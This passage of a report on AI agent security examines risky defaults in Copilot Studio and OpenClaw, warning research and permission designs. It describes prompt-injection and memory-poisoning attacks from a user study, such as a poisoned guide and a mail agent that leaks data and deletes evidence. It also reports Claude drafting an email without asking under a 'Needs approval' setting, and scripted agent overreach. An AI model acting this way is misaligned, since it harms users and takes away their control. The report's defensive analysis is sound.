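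Microsoft could probably produce the missing figures, since its February article includes ready-made searches for agents without authentication and agents that use the builder's login. But Microsoft also added warnings and administrator controls over the same period, so even if the number of these agents fell steeply, it would be unclear how much of the fall was due to the default.

The only available hint is evidence against the view that defaults matter more than beliefs. Bargury noted that maker credentials were "still a popular option" after they had stopped being the default. He gave no count, but if he was right, many builders were choosing the risky setting on purpose.

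Microsoft has also introduced new permissive defaults. At its Build conference in 2025, it announced Connected Agents, a feature that lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* reports that the feature is on by default for new agents and opens each one to every other agent in the same environment, the workspace where a company groups its agents. A builder who restricted which users could talk to an agent might not think to check which other agents have access to it.

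### What administrators can enforce

In a company, an administrator can overrule both the builder and the default. Microsoft lets administrators cap how many people a builder can share an agent with, and use data policies to stop builders from adding event triggers. A preview control described in Microsoft's *Configure authentication controls for agents* lets an administrator require sign-in across an environment. A published agent that breaks this rule stops responding until the agent is fixed.

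Administrators can also forbid maker credentials, which switches every tool on every agent in the affected environments to the end user's login at once. But agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no one is there to sign in. Setting this rule for the shop would shut down the agent that answers its email.

Unless an administrator changes the defaults of these controls, builders can choose either type of credentials. The control that forbids maker credentials has also been delayed. In notices reproduced by the IT company itelio, Microsoft announced a preview for August 2025, then gave the general release date as September 19, October 30 and finally August 25, 2026. According to the general release notices, the control is off by default.

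Moving a decision from the builder to an administrator helps only if the administrator makes it. If most builders accept the settings they are given, many administrators probably do too. Maxwell-Stewart thinks so, and says companies usually lack the protective controls because all of them are optional, though he offers no data.

The settings also need careful reading. In the sign-in control, "Allow all supported authentication methods" sounds like the most permissive choice but blocks anonymous access. "No authentication" is the option that permits anonymous access, and it also lets builders require a sign-in.

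Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes newer checks that go further than a warning and would prevent a builder from sharing an agent that relies on maker credentials. Microsoft planned to begin the preview on July 24, 2026, according to itelio. Builders could still experiment with their own login while nobody else was using the agent, when doing so does the least harm.

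Some organizations choose the defaults for their builders. In Britain's National Health Service, *Copilot Extensibility FAQ's* tells staff that a set of connectors is on by default after a risk assessment. Each organization within the service must still decide what data its agents may use, and staff may not build agents for clinical work.

Administrators also need reliable records of what builders change. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that for about four weeks in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log certain changes to agents' sharing and authentication settings. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 5, but Datadog reported in March 2026 that two of the four affected event types were again being logged unreliably. An administrator who relied on those records could have missed a builder opening an agent to the public.

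### OpenClaw has no administrator

A person who installs OpenClaw on their own laptop is both its builder and its administrator, so nobody else will tighten a setting they overlook. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, advice that draws on the experience of government agencies and companies that had tried the software. It describes OpenClaw's settings as "permissive by default".

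By default, an OpenClaw agent has the same privileges as the computer account that installed it. It can open any file that account can open, including the keys and login tokens OpenClaw stores, unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent to part of the system. This resembles maker credentials, but covers a person's whole computer instead of one connected service.

OpenClaw also often trusts whatever arrives through a connected chat channel, so an agent added to a shared Slack channel may accept instructions from anyone there without checking who they are. IMDA says OpenClaw has no built-in way to give different people different permissions. The owner has to limit who can post in the channel or add an approval step. An owner who thinks of the channel as a convenient place to chat with an assistant could let every member use the owner's files without ever seeing a setting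 called "credentials".

Another default makes mistakes harder to investigate. OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, so an owner who restarts the machine after something goes wrong may erase the evidence.

IMDA wants people to accept these risks intentionally, not because they overlooked a default. But some of its recommendations are too hard for most non-experts. One is to route the agent's outgoing traffic through a separate program that inserts the real passwords, so that the agent never holds them. Others are much easier, such as using a spare device and giving the agent its own accounts. IMDA did not study how owners configure OpenClaw. The project had also had more than 100 updates by late April 2026, so some of these defaults may have changed since.

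### Builders who change the setting

Safe defaults do little if builders have good reasons to abandon them. Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft help forum in January that he wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests, through an agent that used his own read-only access. He considered that access sufficient. After other advice failed, a coworker showed him the option for maker-provided credentials, and it worked.

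The blog It Ain't Boring describes a builder who had not planned to use maker-provided credentials but switched to them because the end-user login kept failing, even though the connection appeared to be in order. The agent then started working. Outside companies can encourage the same choice. Optrix's *Copilot Studio MCP Integration*, a setup guide for the company's own product, suggests selecting maker-provided credentials so that one set of security settings applies to all users.

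These three anecdotes don't show how often builders change the setting, but they do suggest that the default is only part of what a product makes easy. Duffy knew what he was sharing and wanted to share it, so he might have made the same choice under any default. The blogger would probably have kept the safe setting if signing in had worked. If so, fixing the sign-in process would have protected the agent better than any explanation of credentials.

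### What a platform cannot know

How strict a default can be depends on what the agent is for. A bank's public website, Microsoft notes, should greet everyone but show account details only after sign-in. An agent for employees should require sign-in from the start. Zenity also accepts that some customer-service chatbots need no authentication. A platform that banned anonymous access would break these public uses, but allowing it freely would expose the help-desk agent.

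A platform can recognize some dangerous combinations of settings without knowing the builder's purpose. Copilot Studio can detect when an agent has no sign-in step, its tools use the builder's login, and the builder is about to publish it. A bank's greeting page needs to work without a sign-in, but it doesn't need the builder's login. The default could therefore allow a public agent but block it from using an employee's login, and leave the rare exceptions to an administrator.

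Strict limits could also drive employees to unapproved tools. If a company forbids maker credentials and an employee's background agent stops working, the employee could install OpenClaw on a laptop and lose every central protection. Microsoft's survey figure doesn't show why employees used unapproved agents. They may have wanted a better product, or their company may have offered none. Nobody appears to have compared unapproved use before and after a company tightened its rules, so this objection is plausible but untested.

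### Who is responsible

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a responsibility shared along the supply chain. It expects model developers to anticipate how others will use their models and to keep working on defenses against prompt injection. Deployers, who provide agents to users, should isolate the agents, give them as little access as possible and watch for unusual behavior. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to grant, and the Forum notes that more access increases the possible damage. It also gives roles to the companies that supply tools and to the websites and merchants that agents deal with.

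The support worker who built the help-desk agent doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The worker becomes a deployer by providing the agent to colleagues, but probably can't isolate it or monitor it for attacks. The colleagues are users, but they never decided how much access to grant the agent.

The Forum also says that security guidance should match what each party directly controls. The support worker can choose a narrower database connection and a smaller group of users. The company's administrator can forbid anonymous access to agents that hold customer records. Microsoft sets the defaults that apply when neither of them acts. An OpenClaw owner has to do both the support worker's and the administrator's jobs, starting from defaults that the project's developers chose.

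## Do warnings change what people do?

A platform can warn builders about a risky setting instead of forbidding it. Copilot Studio warns anyone who removes sign-in from an agent but still lets them publish it. Such a warning can correct a mistaken belief only if the builder reads it.

Security researchers have tested warnings on phone owners and web users for many years, and more recently on people working with AI agents. The participants were using products built by others. The Android phone research is closest to a builder's situation because it concerns a decision about access.

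### Permission lists on phones

In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions, such as "Read contact data" or "Full Internet access," before installing an app. The owner could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. An employee who connects an agent to a mailbox faces much the same choice.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of whether people used the permissions list. In a survey of 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 people in the San Francisco area install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 whose attention they could judge, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look,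 and ten didn't know it existed.

Looking at a permission didn't guarantee that people understood it. Each person in the survey answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. However, 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but misjudged its extent.

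Some respondents seem to have relied on the large headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money," and 32% of those asked thought it let the app charge their credit card. Only 35% correctly said that it let the app make calls. The shop owner could misread a heading such as "Orders" in the same way.

The list did help a minority. Five of the 25 people in the second study could describe a specific time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions.

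### Browser warnings

Warnings in web browsers have worked better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013 to people who had agreed to share usage data. When the warning was about a website suspected of spreading malicious software or stealing passwords, people continued past it only 9% to 23% of the time, depending on the browser and the type of threat.

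People were less likely to heed warnings that the browser couldn't confirm a private connection to the right website. They continued past 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Ignoring them was often reasonable, because a badly configured website could trigger one without any attacker. By contrast, nearly all the warnings about malicious software and password theft were correct.

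Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how often they showed the warning. Firefox remembered by default that a person had accepted a website, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one website but visited another nine times would have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Warnings also seem to work better when they interrupt people. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake shopping emails that linked to password-stealing websites. Ninety percent fell for the attack when Internet Explorer showed a warning that was easy to overlook, compared with 45% when its warning blocked the page until they responded. Nobody fell for it with Firefox's blocking warning.

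### Obeying without understanding

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues at Google tried to write a connection warning that people would understand. They cite earlier interviews with 10 people trained in computer security and 20 without that training. Six of the untrained people thought they could ignore a connection warning on a bank's website because banks have good security. But a bank is unlikely to trigger a warning by mistake, so a warning there should worry them more.

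The new warning replaced technical terms with "Your connection is not private" and listed examples of what an attacker might steal. It also had a bright blue button for leaving the page and hid the option to continue behind a link labeled "Advanced."

After Chrome adopted the new warning, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. But in surveys with 7,537 responses, few people understood any of the warnings tested, including the new one. The new warning slightly improved their understanding of where the threat came from, but not of anything else. Felt and colleagues attribute the rise in obeyed warnings to the visual design, which made the safe choice look like the normal one.

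The redesign therefore worked much like changing a default. It made the safe choice easier without correcting people's beliefs. A similar warning could protect a shop's customers even if the owner never learned what prompt injection was, but it would do less to protect them if the owner built the next agent on a platform without that warning.

### Habituation

Even a good warning loses some of its effect when people see it often, which psychologists call habituation. In the Android study, ten people knew about permissions but didn't look at them, and three of those ten said they used to. At the time, about 90% of apps triggered the permissions list, so it did little to single out the dangerous ones.

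*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied habituation to warnings with brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment. By the end of the field experiment, people obeyed permission warnings much less often, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, reports a 20% benefit from varying the appearance.

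Getting used to ordinary notifications can also make people respond less to security warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports this effect in two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It can happen even when people consciously know the difference between the two. Making security warnings look different, or having people respond to them in a different way, reduced the effect. A builder who has dismissed a dozen tips and update notices while configuring an agent may therefore also dismiss the one message about sign-in.

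### An experiment with compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 303 adults who used AI agents in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace the researchers had built. The participants, recruited through Prolific, were well educated. Most used AI every day or frequently, and 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs. The researchers configured the agents, so none of the participants took part as builders.

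Each person did three of nine tasks, which took about 40 minutes in total including surveys. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. In five tasks, the attack was in something the agent read:

- A job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter.
- An applicant's CV contained hidden text that inflated their qualifications.
- A patient's questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high depression score.
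- Comments in a job candidate's code distorted the agent's assessment of it.
- A web page led the agent to stop searching and invent its sources.

Three other attacks affected an agent's memory. A coding agent recommended a malicious package from a poisoned guide. An agent that booked appointments copied a user's recent heart surgery into a flight booking. A mail agent sent personal information to an attacker, then deleted the attacker's email and its own reply. In the ninth task, the description of a ride-hailing tool contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

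The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of warning. A static notice appeared once, at the start, and only 24% of the people who received it confirmed noticing it. A persistent reminder, made up of an icon and a short message, appeared with every response from the agent. An interactive alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the static notice was better than nothing.

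For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer then described what had seemed wrong, so the researchers could judge whether they had identified the attack.

### Noticing an attack and identifying it

Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interactive alert. Li and colleagues describe these as percentages of people, but they must be percentages of tasks, because no whole number of people makes 8.6% of the static group's 183 members. That group did 549 tasks, and 47 of those make 8.6%. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something in at least one task. That is still a poor result, but much better than the paper's headline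 that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks.

The group sizes are also inconsistent. They are 101, 103 and 99 in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results tables, and only the second set fits all three percentages. Random assignment to equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the researchers may have run part of the static-notice test at another time or with different people. If so, the warning may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

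The two stronger warnings clearly did better than the static notice. The interactive alert's lead over the reminder, 45 of 180 tasks against 36 of 180, is much less certain. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about a quarter of the time.

People identified the attacks correctly less often than they noticed something. The paper's introduction gives the rate of correct identification as 2.7%. A later passage uses the same figure for "perception" with the static notice and compares it with 17.2% for the interactive alert. Both figures, which work out to 15 of 549 tasks and 31 of 180, are probably identification rates, since they are well below the rates for noticing. If so, people who noticed something identified it correctly about a third of the time with the static notice and two-thirds of the time with the alert.

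The real rates may be lower still. After asking what people had noticed in a task, the questionnaire explained the attack and asked how serious it was. Anyone who read this before answering questions about another task had a strong hint that something might be wrong there too. The alert may also have made people more inclined to answer "Yes" or "Unsure" whether or not they saw a problem. Tasks without attacks would have shown how often people reported problems that didn't exist, but Li and colleagues don't describe any.

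The main results also concern what people reported noticing, not what they did about it. An employee might find a ranking of applicants odd and still hire the person at the top. The browser studies provide stronger evidence about behavior because they recorded whether people turned back.

### When checking is easy

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with interactive alert |
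|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much effort it took to check the agent's work. People could spot the German word "Universität" by rereading the cover letter, and could discover that a source didn't exist by trying to open it. But to check a competitor's fare, they had to look up the price elsewhere. The email task was even harder to check because the agent had deleted the evidence, so someone who responded to the alert by carefully reading the inbox would have found nothing wrong.

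This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how hard each task was to check, and the tasks also differed in other ways, such as how strange the result looked. Only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15% is about three people and 40% is about eight.

If the explanation is right, an alert should include the evidence a person needs to judge it. If the alert for the shop's agent said "This reply may be unsafe," the owner would have to read the whole exchange and guess. If it said "This reply contains an address from a different customer's order," the owner could check it in seconds. But software that could detect this reliably could also block the reply, so the owner wouldn't need a warning.

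### Six patterns of error

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six habits of thought that they believe make people easier to deceive.

| Pattern | What people do |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunneling | Concentrate on the job and miss the warning |
| Partial verification | Check the first few results and trust the rest |
| Utility override | Accept a security risk because the agent is useful |
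| Transparency preference | Take a warning as the sign of a well-made system |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assume that an agent that performs well is also safe |
| Vigilance degradation | Check less after good experiences |

The researchers illustrate each pattern with a quotation but don't count how many people showed it. They also argue that the patterns build on one another, with people first appreciating a useful agent, then checking it less, and finally giving up judgment altogether. Their evidence for this sequence is a series of remarks, and they could hardly have observed it in a 40-minute experiment.

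"Utility override" may be the reasonable trade-off that Herley described when a person knowingly accepts a risk to save hours of work. The other patterns are easier to recognize as mistakes. For example, Summer Yue's trust in her email agent after weeks of good behavior looks like vigilance degradation.

Li and colleagues also argue that people know when a task is risky but act no more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, participants give this rating only after being told about the attack, so they may not have thought the task was risky while they were doing it.

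Participants' confidence did not predict whether they noticed attacks. Before the experiment, about three-quarters felt sure they could spot problems with AI. More confident participants noticed attacks 8.0% of the time and less confident ones 8.9%, a difference easily explained by chance. People who distrusted the agent's output during a task noticed more attacks (23.2% against 7.0%), but they may have distrusted it only because they had seen something wrong.

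### Warnings that increase trust

Some participants trusted AI more after the experiment, particularly those who received one of the two stronger warnings and still missed the attacks. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." These participants apparently took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them.

Relaxing a little because a system gives warnings makes sense if the system catches most attacks. But these participants had just finished tasks in which every agent was compromised, and the warnings hadn't helped them notice. After fixing the one problem a platform warned about, a builder could make the same mistake by taking the absence of further warnings as proof that the agent was safe.

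Li and colleagues conclude that people welcome interruptions that protect them. Their evidence is that the group with interactive alerts rated the experience as more pleasant than the other groups did. Within that group, however, people who missed the attacks, and so benefited least from the alerts, gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed something gave 3.96.

More than 90% of those who noticed an attack after receiving a reminder or an alert said they would be more cautious in future. This result covers only the minority in each group who noticed something, although the paper's introduction attributes it to "deceived users." These participants were also predicting their own behavior just after learning about the attacks, and the researchers didn't check later whether it changed.

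### Whether experts did worse

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox," in which people with advanced IT or coding skills were worse at noticing attacks than others. They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and don't question how the agent produced it. If they are right, teaching builders more about technology could make them worse at noticing attacks.

The experts scored lower with all three kinds of warning. The table below shows the number of tasks in which each group noticed something, calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if experts and others were equally good.

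| Warning | Experts | Others | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) | 24% |
| Persistent reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) | 60% |
| Interactive alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) | 53% |

None of these gaps is statistically reliable. Even with all three combined, the probability of seeing gaps this large by chance is about 17%. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation treats three tasks by one person as if three different people had done them. The static group had 69 experts, but the other two had only 29 and 21.

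The experts also faced a different mix of attacks. The researchers gave people with relevant backgrounds one set of tasks, two about code and one about a medical report. In one of the coding tasks, no expert noticed the attack, while 8.1% of the others did. The percentages would fit 22 experts and 37 others, in which case three people account for the whole difference.

The evidence about education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But an advanced degree doesn't necessarily include training in computer security, and most IT jobs don't either, so the experiment can't show how security experts would have done.

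Browser data are mixed too. Akhawe and Felt found that people who used Linux or test versions of a browser, and so were probably more technical, ignored some kinds of warning more often. But Linux users of Chrome ignored 64.2% of connection warnings, compared with 71.1% for Windows users. The evidence suggests that technical skill doesn't reliably make people heed warnings or notice attacks, but it doesn't establish that skill makes them worse at either.

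### False alarms in everyday use

Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so participants were always right to take the alert seriously. Most of the shop owner's tasks would contain no attack, so an alert could be a false alarm.

Suppose the shop's software catches every successful attack but also flags 1% of ordinary replies. At 30 replies a day, the owner would see about 110 false alarms a year. If the shop receives 100 hostile emails a year and its agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, an attack would succeed about once every five years. The owner would see more than 500 false alarms for each real one.

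The 1% is invented, but the problem remains unless false alarms are extremely rare. An owner who learned from experience would soon ignore the alerts, and would nearly always be right to do so. Better models make this worse because they reduce the number of real attacks but not necessarily the number of false alarms. The 25.0% in the experiment probably overstates how well the same kind of alert would work after a few months in a real shop.

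Approval prompts, which ask a person to accept or refuse an agent's action, can wear people out in the same way.

### Warning builders before they publish

A warning to a builder avoids some of these problems. HAT-Lab's alerts warned that something might have gone wrong in the agent's output, whereas Copilot Studio can determine with certainty whether an agent has a sign-in step. The builder can check the setting at once and usually change it with a few clicks. Most builders also publish agents far less often than they read an agent's replies, so they are less likely to get used to the warning. A builder who heeds it can protect everyone who later uses the agent.

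Other differences make the builder's warning less likely to work. It comes when the builder has finished the agent and wants to show it to colleagues. If the builder tests the agent afterwards, it will answer questions exactly as before, so the builder will see no sign that ignoring the warning was a mistake. A builder who republishes after every small correction may also see the same warning many times in one afternoon.

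Some public agents don't need a sign-in step. If they trigger the same warning as agents connected to customer records, builders will learn that the warning often doesn't matter. The platform should therefore reserve it for dangerous combinations of settings.

The Chrome redesign suggests how such a warning might look. A message for the shop's agent could read, "Anyone with the link can see all your customers' orders." A bright button would turn on sign-in and publish the agent, while the option to publish without sign-in would be behind a link. The agent would still have to work with sign-in on, though. If customers have no accounts, the owner will go back and publish without it.

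Microsoft doesn't appear to have published figures on what builders do after they see Copilot Studio's warnings. Knowing how many builders see a warning would be of little use without also knowing how many then change the setting and whether they change it back. There also doesn't seem to be an experiment on similar warnings from other agent platforms.

### The missing experiment

A platform could test warnings on its own customers, as Google did with Chrome. It would select builders without security training who were about to publish an agent with a risky combination of settings, such as access to private records and no sign-in. It would randomly show each builder the current warning, a version that named the exact data at risk, or a version that also made the safe choice more prominent. It would show the same warnings to some builders of harmless public agents, to count how many restricted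 their agents unnecessarily.

The main measure should be the agent's settings, recorded on the day of publication and again a month later, because a builder might turn on sign-in and then turn it off when a colleague complains. The platform would also have to count builders who gave up on the agent or moved it elsewhere. If 60% of agents stayed risky after the current warning, about 390 builders in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 50%. The researchers could measure habituation by following people who published several agents.

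Each builder would also say, before and after the warning, what a stranger with the link could get the agent to reveal. If the specific wording improved these answers and the builders then fixed their agents, the problem was probably mistaken beliefs. If the answers improved but the settings stayed the same, the builders may have knowingly accepted the risk or found the safe setting too hard to use. If the prominent button changed the settings but the answers stayed as wrong as before, the result would match Chrome's, and the screen's design would have mattered more than builders' beliefs.

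## Approving each action, writing rules in advance, or leaving the decision to a model

Suppose the shop owner now gives the agent a tool for issuing refunds. A warning may make the owner reconsider before publishing the agent, but once it is running, a person or software has to decide whether to issue each refund. Agent products handle that decision in three main ways.

With per-action approval, the agent stops before each refund and the owner accepts or refuses it. The owner sees the actual customer and amount, and may have information the software lacks, such as that the customer was already refunded by phone. But every refund interrupts the owner.

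With a standing rule, the owner decides in advance whether the agent can make all refunds, must ask about each one, or can never make them. The owner can do this at a quiet moment, and ordinary software can apply the rule no matter how persuasive a hostile email is. But the owner has to choose before seeing the individual cases.

With automated review, a second model decides whether each refund may go ahead. A model doesn't get bored, and it can weigh circumstances that a simple rule ignores. But it has to guess what the owner would want, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

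### From a preference to an enforced rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set their own permissions, most from academic papers. It describes three steps between what a person wants and what the agent can do. The person might want, for instance, to approve any refund over $50.

1. **Specification.** The owner expresses the preference by writing a sentence, choosing from a menu or writing a formal rule. Some proposals skip this step and have a model predict what the owner would want.
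2. **Derivation.** The system turns the preference into an internal rule, such as "if the tool is *refund* and the amount is over 50, ask." A menu choice may need no translation, but a model usually has to interpret a sentence.
3. **Enforcement.** When the agent requests a refund, something compares the request with the rule. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, while a model may not.

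Enforcing a rule perfectly in code doesn't fix a mistake in the rule. If the rule applies to each refund separately, the agent can pay $40 twice for the same order, and the code will allow both payments because each one follows the rule.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals. Twelve demand little effort from the user. Eleven have a formal specification, meaning that they express rules in a language with an exact, checkable meaning. Twelve have deterministic enforcement, which gives the same result for the same request. They conclude that no proposal has all three. They find this surprising, because several proposals combine two, which suggests that a system with all three is technically achievable. Such a system would still have to resolve some tensions, because most people can't write formal rules, and if they write ordinary sentences instead, a model has to work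 out what the sentences mean. Asking the user about everything avoids both problems but takes a lot of effort.

The researchers' lists contradict their conclusion that no proposal has all three qualities, because they place a system called FORGE in all three groups. It qualifies because it accepts policies in ordinary language, turns them into formal rules and enforces those rules with code. The researchers also reviewed an earlier version of the same work, which required users to write structured rules, and may not have updated their conclusion when they added FORGE. But FORGE uses a model to translate the user's sentence into a formal rule, and a shop owner who can't read that rule has no easy way to check that it means what they wrote.

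### Settings in commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Where they could, they granted each agent one or two permissions, such as access to a Gmail account. They gave each agent tasks under every available setting.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat prompted users to approve every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

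Claude had three permission settings, "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking the user. According to a log, the software had marked the action as needing no approval, and Claude's output attributed this to permission inferred from the request. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but anyone who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked first. Users could only be sure of preventing such actions by blocking the tool entirely.

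A builder who misunderstood that setting would have been misled by its label. The products' code is secret, so the researchers could judge only from what they observed, and the products may have changed since the test.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three designs in an experiment with 113 American adults. Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry but didn't screen for security training. Participants supervised a scripted agent. One group also set rules for it, a small part of a builder's work, but nobody chose its tools or shared it with others.

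Everyone followed the same imaginary day, in which the agent sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

The 34 people in the per-action group accepted or refused each of the 18 actions. The 35 in the standing-rule group first chose "do it automatically," "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

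For the 44 people in the automated-review group, a model had judged the actions before the study. It allowed eight and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Because the model never refused an action, this group tested a filter that decides which actions a person reviews, rather than a model that makes the final decision.

The standing-rule group blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for automated review. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The first gap remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but the second narrowly did not.

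Rules reduced interruptions from 18 per person to an average of 10.9. But once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, participants saved only about 13 seconds compared with approving each action, with an uncertainty range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Longer use would probably save more time, because people set the rules only once.

### What happened after people chose "ask"

The 35 people in the standing-rule group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask," 16 "never" and 10 "allow." They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who refused 66 and approved 133. Those approvals accounted for 90% of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

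The group approved a larger share of the requests it saw than either of the others, for every one of the seven actions.

| Unrequested action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
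| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

This difference accounts for the whole shortfall. If the standing-rule group had approved each action as often as the per-action group did, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the per-action group.

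Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts, since people who disliked an action could have ruled it out with "never," leaving more willing people to answer. But this can't explain all of it. A group as willing as the per-action group would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had led to a prompt, the approval rate would have been about 50%, well short of 67%.

Tiredness doesn't explain it either, because the standing-rule group answered far fewer questions than the per-action group. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, as some people did after seeing interactive alerts, but Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. All three groups said they felt in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they stopped.

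### Preferring without committing

Yan concludes that people can state a preference without committing to a rule that decides what the agent should do. Participants' answers before the simulated day show this more directly than the totals. They considered two examples from each category, such as paying a small necessary fee and buying an optional extra. In 66 cases, a participant answered the two examples differently, which made "ask" a natural choice for the category. In another 52 cases, the participant wanted the agent to ask in both examples.

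In the other 22 cases, someone answered "never" for both examples or "do it automatically" for both. The person chose the matching rule for the whole category in only half of these cases, and chose "ask" in nearly all the others.

The participants' caution about choosing "never" made some sense, since they didn't know what the agent would do later. "Never spend money" would have stopped the ride to the airport. In the simulated day, "never access private information" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" while only ten chose "never."

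It's debatable whether approving an unrequested action is a mistake. A traveler may be glad that the agent offered insurance, and nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. The pattern is the same without that call, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61% for the other six actions. More troubling, people in the standing-rule group approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for kinds of action they had earlier said the agent should never take on its own. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, or may have objected only to the agent acting without asking.

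The simulation also had no attacker. The agent described every action honestly, whereas someone who had hijacked a real agent would try to make a harmful request look routine. No money or private data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The four broad categories were fixed, so people who wanted to allow purchases under $20 had to choose "ask." More specific rules might have worked better.

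Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random either. Nineteen of the 35 people in the standing-rule group joined later, when Yan was recruiting for that group alone. Among the people Yan had assigned at random, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing-rule group.

A firm rule also has to cover the right tools. Yan separately built software that used a model to sort real tools into categories based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation where the user had chosen "never," the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. An owner who wrote "never delete anything" could still have a working deletion tool if the software had put that tool in the wrong category.

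### Predicting what a person would allow

If people find rules hard to write and questions tiresome, a model could learn their preferences from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans through Prolific to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with particular tools, such as giving a travel service a passport number. They could choose to always share the data, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

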